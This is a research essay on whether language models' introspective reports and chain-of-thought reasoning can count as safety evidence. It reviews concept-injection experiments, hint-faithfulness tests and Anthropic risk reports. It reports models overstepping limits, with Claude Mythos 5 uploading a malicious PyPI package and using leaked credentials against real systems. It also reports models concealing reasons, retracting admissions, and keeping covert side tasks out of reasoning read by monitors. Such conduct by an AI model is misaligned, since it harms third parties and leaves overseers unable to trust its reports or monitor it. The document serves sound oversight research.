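- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
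- **Internality.** The influence runs inside the network. A model that works out its state by reading its own earlier replies does not qualify.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in the state before it says so. An urge to say "love" that happens to complete the sentence "I am thinking about love" does not qualify.

A model that calls itself a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is accurate. But it probably learned to say this in training and would say it even if its architecture were different, so the description isn't grounded.

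Borsboom and colleagues' causal view of validity explains why grounding matters most for a safety case. Internality matters too, because a developer can read a model's earlier replies without the model's help. The fourth criterion is less important, because a report could be useful evidence of a hidden goal even if the model turned the goal directly into words. Lindsey also says his experiments provide only indirect evidence for this criterion.

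### How concept injection works

Lindsey's main method is concept injection, which adds an activation pattern for a concept to a running model. For the concept "bread", it works as follows:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the activations for "bread". What remains is a pattern associated with bread in particular.
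3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. On injection trials, add the pattern to the activations at the same layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply. On control trials, add nothing.
5. Have another model judge the reply.

In symbols, step 4 is:

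*new activations = original activations + strength × pattern*

The judge counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before the first mention of the concept, so that the model could not have noticed the injection by reading its own reply.

Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect anything. The true rate of false claims could still be as high as 3%, by the formula for zero errors in the previous section. A claim of detection would then have a likelihood ratio of at least about 7, which makes it fairly good evidence of an injection. Denials were much less informative because the models missed most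 injections. Both models are several releases older than those in use in late 2026, and newer models may have different rates.

In one of the odder failures, the model denied detecting a thought after an injection of "ocean", but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected pattern had clearly affected the reply.

The question also made a large difference. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. This is closer to the situation of a developer asking about an unknown goal, who can't tell the model what to look for.

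In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's response, then asked whether it had meant to say the word. The model normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often claimed the word as its own, sometimes with an invented reason. Its answer depended on its activations, as a grounded report should, but it was wrong about what had happened.

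### Causal bypassing

An intervention on an internal state is a good test of a report only if it affects the report through that state. A mechanic who drains a tank to test its fuel gauge might knock the gauge's wire loose. The needle would fall, correctly showing less fuel, but because of the loose wire rather than the fuel level.

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this problem causal bypassing, as Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. It amounts to a difference between two causal diagrams:

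*Grounded report: intervention → state → report*

*Causal bypassing: intervention → state, and separately intervention → report*

In both diagrams, the report is accurate and changes when researchers intervene. For example, fine-tuning can create separate mechanisms for choosing and describing, and a hint in a prompt can affect an answer and its explanation by separate routes.

Morris and Plunkett thought that detecting an injection was the strongest existing test against bypassing, in which an injected pattern produces a report without the model registering the change. A pattern for "bread" has nothing to do with the idea of being injected, so it is hard to see how it could produce the words "I detect an injected thought" unless the model registered the change. Naming the concept is weaker evidence, because the pattern makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model registers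 the change.

The model could still say "yes" without having noticed anything. The bread pattern might incline it to talk about bread, and claiming to detect an injection gives it a chance to do so. Similarly, someone who badly wants to talk about their holiday might answer "yes" when asked if anything unusual happened this week, just to bring it up.

In a follow-up experiment inspired by the philosopher Derek Shiller, Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread after either answer. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. That is only nine successes, but Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, found something similar in two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. In one prompt, they promised a reward for detection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. The models still detected some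 injections and made no false claims, so a wish to mention the concept probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

### A general shift towards "yes"

Injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no". The number of "yes" answers did not rise.

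However, counting answers can miss a general shift toward "yes". A model's log odds of "yes" are the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Suppose an injection adds 4 to the log odds for every question. If the model is asked whether the Moon is made of cheese and starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change to show up in a typical count. If it is asked whether it detects an injection and starts at −3, the probability rises from 5% to 73%. The model would seem to detect injections, even though the injection shifted the log odds equally for both questions.

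Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, therefore measured the log odds directly in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared a question about injected thoughts with factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and the average difference between them was almost zero, so the apparent detection in this model was entirely a shift towards "yes".

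Larger models show more than this general bias, but how much more depends on the control questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. When they asked Qwen plain factual questions, injection made "yes" less likely. But at many layers Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injections more often than it made either of these claims at that setting, so some of the effect survives. However, a safety case would need controls at least this close to the real question.

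Hahami and colleagues avoided the bias by asking which of several numbered sentences had received an injection, since a general preference for "yes" can't favour one number over another. With five sentences and the best settings, Llama-3.1-8B was right about 88% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a version with ten sentences, its average accuracy across all layers and strengths was only 16.8%, against 10% for guessing. Much of the success therefore depends on the choice of settings.

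In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added the option of answering "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the correct position out of ten in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average. These figures come from the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Injecting random patterns of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. The models were less reliable when nothing had been injected. With one set of labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of those trials.

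### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald also found that their models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies but correctly named the concept in at most 14%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", and it guessed common, concrete and pleasant things whatever the injection was. If the model had partial information about the injected concept, its mistakes should have been related to it, such as "viola" for "violin".

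Further experiments support this interpretation. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, the model claimed to detect an injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, and that the continuing injection then sometimes pushes the right word into the reply.

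Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell a change to their activations from a change to their prompt. In addition to injection trials and ordinary trials, they ran trials in which they altered only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had distinguished injections from ordinary trials, but they often described the altered prompt as an injection too. Even when the researchers offered separate answers for a manipulated prompt and manipulated activations, the models could not reliably tell the two apart.

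Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as such, though they don't claim that models lack this ability. A developer doesn't need to settle that argument, because a report can be useful even if the model doesn't represent its own states as such. But if a model can only report that something is unusual, a developer can't learn from its reports which goal it has.

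In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found some evidence on the other side. They applied a concept's pattern to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed it before asking about injections so that it could not directly push words into the answer. In the best of 24 prompt conditions, they still recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, although the signal never identified "cats" or "bread". But they read this signal from a layer near the end of the network rather than from the model's final answer. As Lederman and Mahowald point out, traces of a concept can persist in a network without the model recognising them.

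### Signals that do not reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which treats each layer's activations as if they were the last layer's and calculates which word they would produce. After an injection, "yes" became very likely around layer 60 of 64 in some prompt conditions, then much less likely in the last few layers. The model's final probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without.

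When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. However, the model's answers to questions that often confuse it, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted towards "yes" by up to 26 percentage points, and in some conditions by more than its answers to the question about injections. The document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy fell from 75% to 38%, worse than guessing. A developer can't assume that encouraging a model to introspect will make its reports more accurate.

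Macar and colleagues looked for the source of these denials in Gemma 3 27B. They found that components they call gates produce a default "no". Many other components, each responding to a different kind of change, together reduce the gates' activity during an injection. If the gates' activity falls far enough, the model answers "yes". When the researchers reset the top-ranked gates to their normal level during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' injected values into runs without an injection, the model's output reported one up to 25% of the time.

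This mechanism seems to develop in post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Across checkpoints of another model, OLMo, the ability appeared only after preference optimisation. Šekrst found that this stage of training strengthens stock denials in small models, but it may also make an occasional "yes" informative.

Training models to refuse harmful requests seems to suppress these reports. When Macar and colleagues removed an activation pattern associated with refusal, at a lower injection strength, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its rate of false claims rose from zero to 7.3%. The likelihood ratio of a denial fell from 0.89 to 0.39, making denials considerably more informative, while a claim of detection still had a ratio of nearly 9. A developer might therefore learn more by questioning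 a modified copy of a model than the released version, but it would have to measure the copy's error rates separately.

Zou and colleagues used a different method and found a similar division of labour. They studied attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A group of 32 heads affected whether a model reported a change at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position it named. Restoring the 32 heads to their normal state suppressed the report even when the later heads still carried the location. Both studies suggest that a model can contain the information needed for a correct report and still answer "no".

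### An injected state that changes behaviour

The concepts of bread and oceans are poor stand-ins for a goal because they don't make a model do anything harmful. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), Ferrara studied a state that does. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had found an activation pattern that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Adding this pattern to a model made harmful choices more common. Calling it a "pain" pattern doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

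Ferrara added this pattern to three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while they completed neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed. He used several controls:

- sham runs, with no pattern added
- random patterns, scaled to disrupt the model's output as much as the pain pattern did
- a text-only condition, in which the model read its altered answer with no pattern active

The last of these shows how much a model could infer from its own words, so it tests internality.

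| Way of detecting the pain pattern | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking the 32-billion-parameter model afterwards | Named pain in 0 of 2,880 trials |
| Asking any of the models while the pattern was active, at about the usual strength | Named pain in at most 1.9% of trials |
| Using an activation probe to tell pain from sadness | 98–100% accurate |
| Training an adapter to report the state | 100% correct on new tasks |
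| Letting the 32-billion-parameter model delete a user's photos or turn on a lamp | Deleted the photos in 80–83% of trials, against 16–29% with the sadness pattern and none in sham runs |

The pattern was therefore present where the model formed its answer and strongly affected behaviour, but the model almost never reported it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, answers to the question about pain gave no information about whether the pattern was present.

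The label "pain" may be part of the problem. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences beginning "I feel", the pain pattern produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and never words for physical pain, so it would be reasonable for a model not to call that state pain. But the model could have reported some other change, and in most configurations it usually said that nothing had changed. Asking for a description in its own words did not help either. At the highest strength, an unaltered copy that read the altered model's answers as someone else's text recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, so it sometimes detected what the altered model did not report.

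The trained adapter shows that the question could be answered correctly, but it did not create a general ability to introspect. In a further test, Ferrara trained it on six patterns and tested it on five new ones. With the wording used in training, it named the new patterns correctly in no more than 6% of trials. It often called sadness "pain", the nearest label it had learned, and reported many other new states as nothing. An introspection adapter trained on known goals could make the same mistakes with an unknown one.

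### Why these results do not reach goals

Some models can, in some settings, report that their activations have changed, and the report depends on the change. This is evidence that they have access to an internal state. But the access is unreliable, varies with the wording of the question, and often doesn't let the model identify the state. The pain experiments also show that a state can drive harmful behaviour without being reported.

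A model that detects injections may still fail to report a goal it acquired in training. Lindsey suggests that models may detect injections by noticing activations that don't fit the context. A goal that was active in most conversations would be part of the model's normal activity, so it might not stand out.

A goal can also be inactive when the interviewer asks about it. An injection is usually present during the question or shortly before it, but a tendency to sabotage code might not affect activations until the model sees the relevant code. To report the tendency before then, the model would need access to a disposition stored in its weights. Lindsey leaves behavioural tendencies and preferences to future work. The closest evidence is the research on shared computation behind choices and reports, but it studied preferences that researchers had trained into the model.

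### Designing the missing studies

A suitable study would begin with a goal that nobody wrote into the training text. Suppose the program that scores a coding assistant's work during reinforcement learning accidentally gives higher marks to code that relies on one cloud provider. Some of the resulting models may learn to steer users towards that provider in many kinds of task. Researchers could train other models the same way except for a corrected scoring program. They would then change the strength of the tendency and check whether the models' reports change with it.

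| Part of the study | What the researchers do | Rival explanation it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Natural origin | Let the goal arise from the scoring error, and check that no training text describes it | The model repeats a description it has read, or the goal stands out because of brief extra training |
| Several ways to change the goal | Strengthen, weaken and remove it by unrelated methods | A side effect of one method changes the report |
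| Separate check of behaviour | Measure in other conversations how often the model favours the provider | The intervention changed what the model says about itself but left the goal alone |
| Text-only condition | Show an unaltered copy the altered model's earlier replies | The model infers the goal from its own output |
| Blind questioning | Hide each model's condition from interviewers and judges, and don't tell the model that anyone has altered it | Leading questions, generous scoring or suggestion |
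| Sham interventions | Disrupt the model equally without changing the goal | The model reports a general disturbance |
| Placebo questions | Ask in the same format about goals the model lacks and about other models | The intervention makes every "yes" more likely |
| Trained reporter | Train a copy to report the goal, then test it on new tasks | A lack of admissions means only that the question could not detect the goal |

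**Changing the goal.** Researchers could strengthen the tendency by continuing the faulty training, weaken it by moving the model's weights part of the way back towards a checkpoint from before the tendency appeared, or remove it by retraining the model on the same tasks with correct scores. They could also add or subtract an activation pattern, provided they derive it from the model's choices. A pattern derived from text about the provider could make the provider's name more likely in any answer, which would reintroduce causal bypassing.

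If reports depend on the goal, they should follow its strength in behaviour, whichever method the researchers used to change it. A simple model of this is:

*log odds of admission = a + b × strength of the goal in behaviour + c for the method used*

If a report is grounded and truthful, *b* should be positive and *c* close to zero for every method. In an invented example, retraining and mixing the weights both cut the rate of favouring the provider from 40% to 20%, but admissions fall from 60% to 30% after retraining and stay at 60% after mixing. The fall in admissions would then probably come from something else that retraining changed. Agreement across methods makes a shared side effect much less likely, but can't rule it out.

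Researchers need to test weakening and removing the goal as well as strengthening it. If they only strengthen it, a model that says "yes" more often after any disturbance will look as though it has access to its internal states. Weakening the goal would reveal this bias, because the model would still say "yes" more often when its admissions should become rarer.

**Shams and placebos.** Researchers can combine these controls into one figure. They measure how much the real intervention changes the log odds of "yes" on the goal question and on the placebo questions, then do the same for the sham:

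*specific effect = (goal − placebo) with the real intervention − (goal − placebo) with the sham*

Suppose the real intervention raises the log odds by 5 on the goal question and by 4 on the placebo questions, and the sham raises both by 3.5. The odds of an admission rise about 150-fold, but the effect specific to the goal is only 1 in log odds, or a factor of 2.7. The placebo questions should start with about the same log odds as the goal question, because the snake-eyelid results suggest that injection moves uncertain answers more than confident ones.

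Sham interventions should disrupt the model's output as much as the real intervention does, as Ferrara's random patterns did. Some should change only the prompt, as in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. When the real intervention retrains the model, a suitable sham is to train it for just as long on an unrelated habit. If this training also increases admissions about the cloud provider, the model is responding to having been changed.

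If researchers strengthen a goal that a model is hiding, the model might deny it more firmly, and an average over many models could then show no effect. To test for concealment, researchers could tell some copies that admitting the goal will lead to retraining, and tell others that it will have no consequences. If a stronger goal reduces admissions only among the copies that expect retraining, the models probably have access to the goal and are concealing it. If it makes no difference in either group, the models more likely lack access to the goal, as long as the trained reporter shows that the question can work.

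Running these studies on a single goal would show whether grounded reports of natural goals are possible, but not how common they are. To estimate a rate of false denials, researchers would need at least about 30 scoring errors that each produced a goal, just as a known-groups test needs that many distinct behaviours. That would be very expensive with the largest models, so most of the work would probably have to use smaller ones. A developer would then need further reason to think the results carry over to larger models.

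When a model denies having a goal and none is known, a developer has nothing to weaken or remove. The developer can instead add goals of increasing strength to copies of the model and find the point at which their answers change. If the copies admit to favouring a provider only once they favour it in 60% of their choices, the original model's denial gives little assurance that it doesn't favour one in 10% of its choices.

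## Reports about reasoning

A model's reasoning is easier to test than its goals, because researchers can change one detail of a question and see whether the answer and the model's account of it change together. A safety case could cite two different kinds of account: the chain of thought, which the model writes before it answers, and the explanation it gives afterwards if someone asks why it gave that answer.

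Suppose a purchasing assistant compares prices and delivery times in its chain of thought, then recommends the more expensive of two suppliers. When a manager later asks why, the assistant replies that reliability mattered most. Only the chain of thought could have affected the recommendation, because the reply came afterward.

### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon, the psychologists behind the think-aloud technique, made a similar distinction for people. From 1980 onwards, they argued that verbal reports are most trustworthy when people say what they are attending to as they work. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head can say "four sixes are 24, carry the two" without changing how they do the calculation, though it may slow them down.

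A report given just after a short task can also be accurate, since the person still remembers much of what they were thinking. It becomes less reliable with delay, or when the interviewer asks for reasons instead of thoughts. People often have to work out a plausible reason to answer "Why did you do it that way?" Ericsson and Simon made this point about Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, which asked people about causes they might never have attended to.

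Even a good think-aloud report leaves things out. An experienced driver changes gear without attending to it and has nothing to say about it.

A model writes its chain of thought while it works, much as a person thinks aloud, but it also uses the text, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. This is closer to doing long multiplication on paper. The person needs the written figures to get the answer, so the figures are a good guide to the arithmetic whether or not the person is honest, but they don't show why the person wanted to multiply those numbers.

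A model's explanation of its reasoning after it has answered resembles a retrospective report, and a model may be in a worse position than a person to give one. Some chat systems delete the chain of thought before the next turn, so the model has only its answer to work from. If the chain of thought is still available, both the model and an outsider can consult it.

### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

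The usual test of a chain of thought gives the model a reason for its answer that the researchers know about:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention hints that influenced their answers. The hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the answer the hint favored, and only one mentioned the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%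 of the time. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options, so there was no hint text for the model to mention. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young scored these cases in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and a separate procedure searched for keywords, then passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

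| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

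The two methods differ most in the professor case. The keyword search accepted any reference to an expert's opinion, while the judge required the reasoning to rely on it. A model could therefore mention the professor, then present an argument that appears to reach the same answer independently, and still pass the keyword search. That text would mislead anyone using it to find out why the model chose its answer.

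Acknowledgement also varied widely between models. By the judge's count, it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its figure in the 2025 study. But Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed, so the increase doesn't show that models have become more candid. An acknowledgement rate applies only to the hints and scoring rule used to measure it, so a developer can't apply it to a different kind of influence.

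The third step of the test also needs a control for answers that would have switched without the hint. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, while 15 switch to each of the other wrong options. About 15 of the 200 would probably have switched anyway, so even a perfectly candid model would have no influence to report in those cases. Counting them as omissions makes the model look less candid than it is.

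How often a developer finds acknowledgements depends heavily on which text they read. Across the 12 models, Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses 10,506 similar cases and finds that models acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning in 55.4% of them, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

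Young describes the gap as systematic suppression, but the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to discuss a hint in their reply. Whatever the cause, the final answer is a much poorer source than the reasoning, and an outside reviewer who can't see the raw reasoning has to rely on it.

### Asking for the reason afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how models explain their answers after someone has altered their reasoning. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, each list almost always included an expected item, such as Einstein among the scientists. The researchers then added an instruction to the model's chain of thought to leave that item out, with a reason that was either plausible, such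 as that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, or extreme, such as hatred of humans. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

| Model | Left the item out, extreme reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Left the item out, plausible reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 5.1% | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 17.9% | 92.9% | 70.9% |
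| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 1.0% | 86.1% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentence clearly affected the lists, but models usually gave another reason, such as wanting a more diverse selection of fields. They were least likely to disclose the true reason when it was most alarming, which is when an accurate report would matter most to a safety case.

The figures for plausible reasons may be too low. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after every run, including those where the model still named the item. If so, DeepSeek-R1 could have disclosed the plausible reason in up to 63% of the runs where it left the item out. The same correction barely changes the figures for extreme reasons. The models also hadn't written the inserted sentence, and training may have made them reluctant to repeat a statement of hatred, whoever wrote it.

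Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its reasoning after one of the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and used credentials leaked by one of the systems that installed the package. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic first concluded that the model believed this, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

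For the later investigation, researchers cut the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to upload the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, even though there was more evidence by then that the internet was real. Describing the question as a private note that operators would not read raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases.

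These questions interrupted the task, so the passage of time can't explain the bad answers. The answers depended partly on who would read them and on what the model had already committed to. Denials were modestly less common in private, which makes them poor evidence for a safety case, even though Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

Admissions of bias were not necessarily better evidence. In another incident, an internal research model also attacked real systems, and later admitted at least some bias in every answer the researchers collected. But the researchers had told the model in their question that it was explaining away evidence, then asked whether that was biased, so a model inclined to agree would have given the same answers.

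Anthropic says it trusts models' chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It also reran the models from edited transcripts, which does not rely on self-report. For a safety case, those reruns seem to be better evidence of what caused an action, as long as the edited transcripts are realistic.

### Evidence from a model that needs its notes

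Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview does not treat the chain of thought as reliable testimony. The company has "little confidence" that any frontier model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. It makes a weaker claim, which it supports with an argument about what the text does for the model. The argument has roughly four steps:

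1. Some harmful tasks need many steps of reasoning, each building on the last.
2. The model can do only a limited amount of this within a single forward pass.
3. It therefore has to write intermediate results in its reasoning text.
4. Human readers can understand what it writes.

If all four hold, and the text contains no trace of such a task, the model is probably not doing sophisticated work on it. Similarly, an auditor could check whether an accountant might be falsifying a large set of books without trusting anything the accountant says, as long as the accountant can't keep all the false figures in their head and the auditor can read every page they write on.

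The argument can still hold despite the results of the hint tests, because a model needs almost no reasoning to copy an answer from a hint and can therefore use the hint without mentioning it in its text. But a long act of sabotage should be harder to plan if the model leaves the plan out of its text.

An experiment on small models shows that a model's stated confidence can affect its reasoning even when it is a poor guide to whether that reasoning is correct. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after each step. The models rarely expressed doubt, and their average stated confidence at the first mistake was still at least 95%. Theron then changed the confidence written at that point. Setting it to 10% rather than 95% raised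 the share of corrected answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points.

The internal research model in Anthropic's investigation behaved similarly when researchers wrote the start of its reasoning. It backed off in every rerun that began with a statement that its target was real, in 14% of those with a neutral opening, and in none that began with a statement that the internet was simulated.

These experiments show that text can steer a model, but the argument in the risk update also requires that the model need the text. Anthropic supports this with evidence that Mythos Preview does better on software engineering tasks when it has more computation for reasoning. In mathematics, it can complete much longer tasks with written reasoning than without, measured by the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

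Anthropic also considered whether the model could do hidden work while writing something irrelevant. Recent Claude models perform slightly better with meaningless filler, such as a sequence of numbers, because each extra token adds a forward pass. Anthropic regards this as a smaller risk because the filler doesn't carry intermediate results forward, so the model can do more calculations in parallel but can't build a long chain of them.

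### What the paraphrase test checked

The fourth step could fail if the model hid information in the formatting of its text. For example, it might use a numbered list instead of a bulleted one to record a fact it needed later. Someone reading the text for its ordinary meaning would miss this.

Anthropic tested for such codes by having Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase the reasoning in 9,000 mathematics transcripts from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Paraphrasing should remove most such codes. Anthropic then fine-tuned the base model on either the original reasoning or the paraphrases, and the two resulting models did about equally well on an internal mathematics test. If the original wording had contained a useful code, the model trained on it should have done better.

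The result is evidence against codes that help with mathematics. It is weaker evidence about the released model, because the test used retrained copies rather than paraphrasing Mythos Preview's reasoning as it worked. If long reinforcement learning had taught the model to use a subtle code, 9,000 examples might have been too few to teach it to a copy, in which case both copies would have scored alike. The transcripts also involved no tools, and most of the sabotage that worries Anthropic would require them.

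Paraphrasing doesn't remove euphemisms. If a model wrote "the efficient approach" when it meant cheating, a faithful paraphrase would keep the misleading meaning, and the model could still use the paraphrased reasoning. The paraphrasing test therefore can't establish that a reader would recognise a harmful plan, even if there is no hidden code.

### When the model can manage without the text

How much a clean chain of thought should reassure a developer depends on the task. Let *n* be the share of harmful attempts that need written reasoning, and *r* the share of those in which a reader would recognise the plan. If the other attempts leave no trace in the text:

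*P(no sign in the text | harmful attempt) = 1 − n × r*

Finding nothing alarming in a model's written reasoning is more reassuring when harmful attempts are likely to need that reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of harmful attempts need written reasoning, and that a reader catches 90% of those and none of the rest. The reader would then miss 19% of all harmful attempts. If harmless work rarely raises an alarm, finding nothing would lower a 5% estimate that the model is attempting harm to about 1%. If only 30% of harmful attempts need written reasoning, an equally careful reader would miss 73% of all attempts, and the estimate would fall only to 3.7%.

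Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging may need little sequential reasoning, and that it has not broadly tested which relevant tasks models can do without extended thinking. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists assessments of covert reasoning among the evidence that belongs in a risk report. Those assessments would be most useful if they covered the harmful tasks themselves, because a model that scores poorly on mathematics without reasoning might still find it easy to give a deliberately poor answer.

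Reports about reasoning will probably also miss some destructive mistakes during coding. When Anthropic reran an earlier version of Mythos Preview from points just before it had taken a destructive action, deliberating in writing generally made the action less likely. A model that deletes the wrong files without deliberating first leaves no reasoning to inspect.

Even on long tasks, a model may avoid naming what it is doing. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. With long chains of thought, earlier Claude models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic attributes the difference to Mythos Preview keeping the side task out of its reasoning text. The rate is low, but the test may be too hard, because the side task appears in the prompt, which may make it difficult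 to avoid mentioning. A goal held only in the model's weights might be easier to leave out.

The PyPI incident suggests a further limit, which is that the argument applies only to what a plan needs to contain. Mythos 5 wrote openly about registering accounts, looking for a phone number and publishing the package, as the argument would predict, since the work was long and each step depended on earlier ones. The model's text was wrong about whether the systems were real, but the plan did not depend on that. In five places, the model noted that its next step would work either way.

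Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. In one set of reruns, adding evidence that the internet was real increased how often the model said its target might be real from 11% to 88%, but the model left its permitted environment about as often as before. It stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

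A monitor that read the chain of thought would have missed this incident because it would have accepted the claim that everything was simulated. The text would have been enough to establish what the model was doing, but the monitor should have checked separately whether the targets were real. In a safety case, reasoning text is therefore better evidence about the steps of a long plan than about the beliefs or motives behind it.

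### Training pressure on the text

The argument also assumes that training has not taught the model to disguise its reasoning. Suppose the program that scores a model's work lowers the score when the chain of thought mentions cheating. The model could then score better by cheating less, or by cheating just as often and mentioning it less.

Anthropic tries to avoid this by not training against monitors that read the reasoning. But a technical error exposed the chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but it thinks the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets.

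Mythos Preview was also under indirect pressure from its early training on transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the oldest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview could in principle have inherited a habit of writing innocent-looking text from them, without anyone rewarding that habit in its own training.

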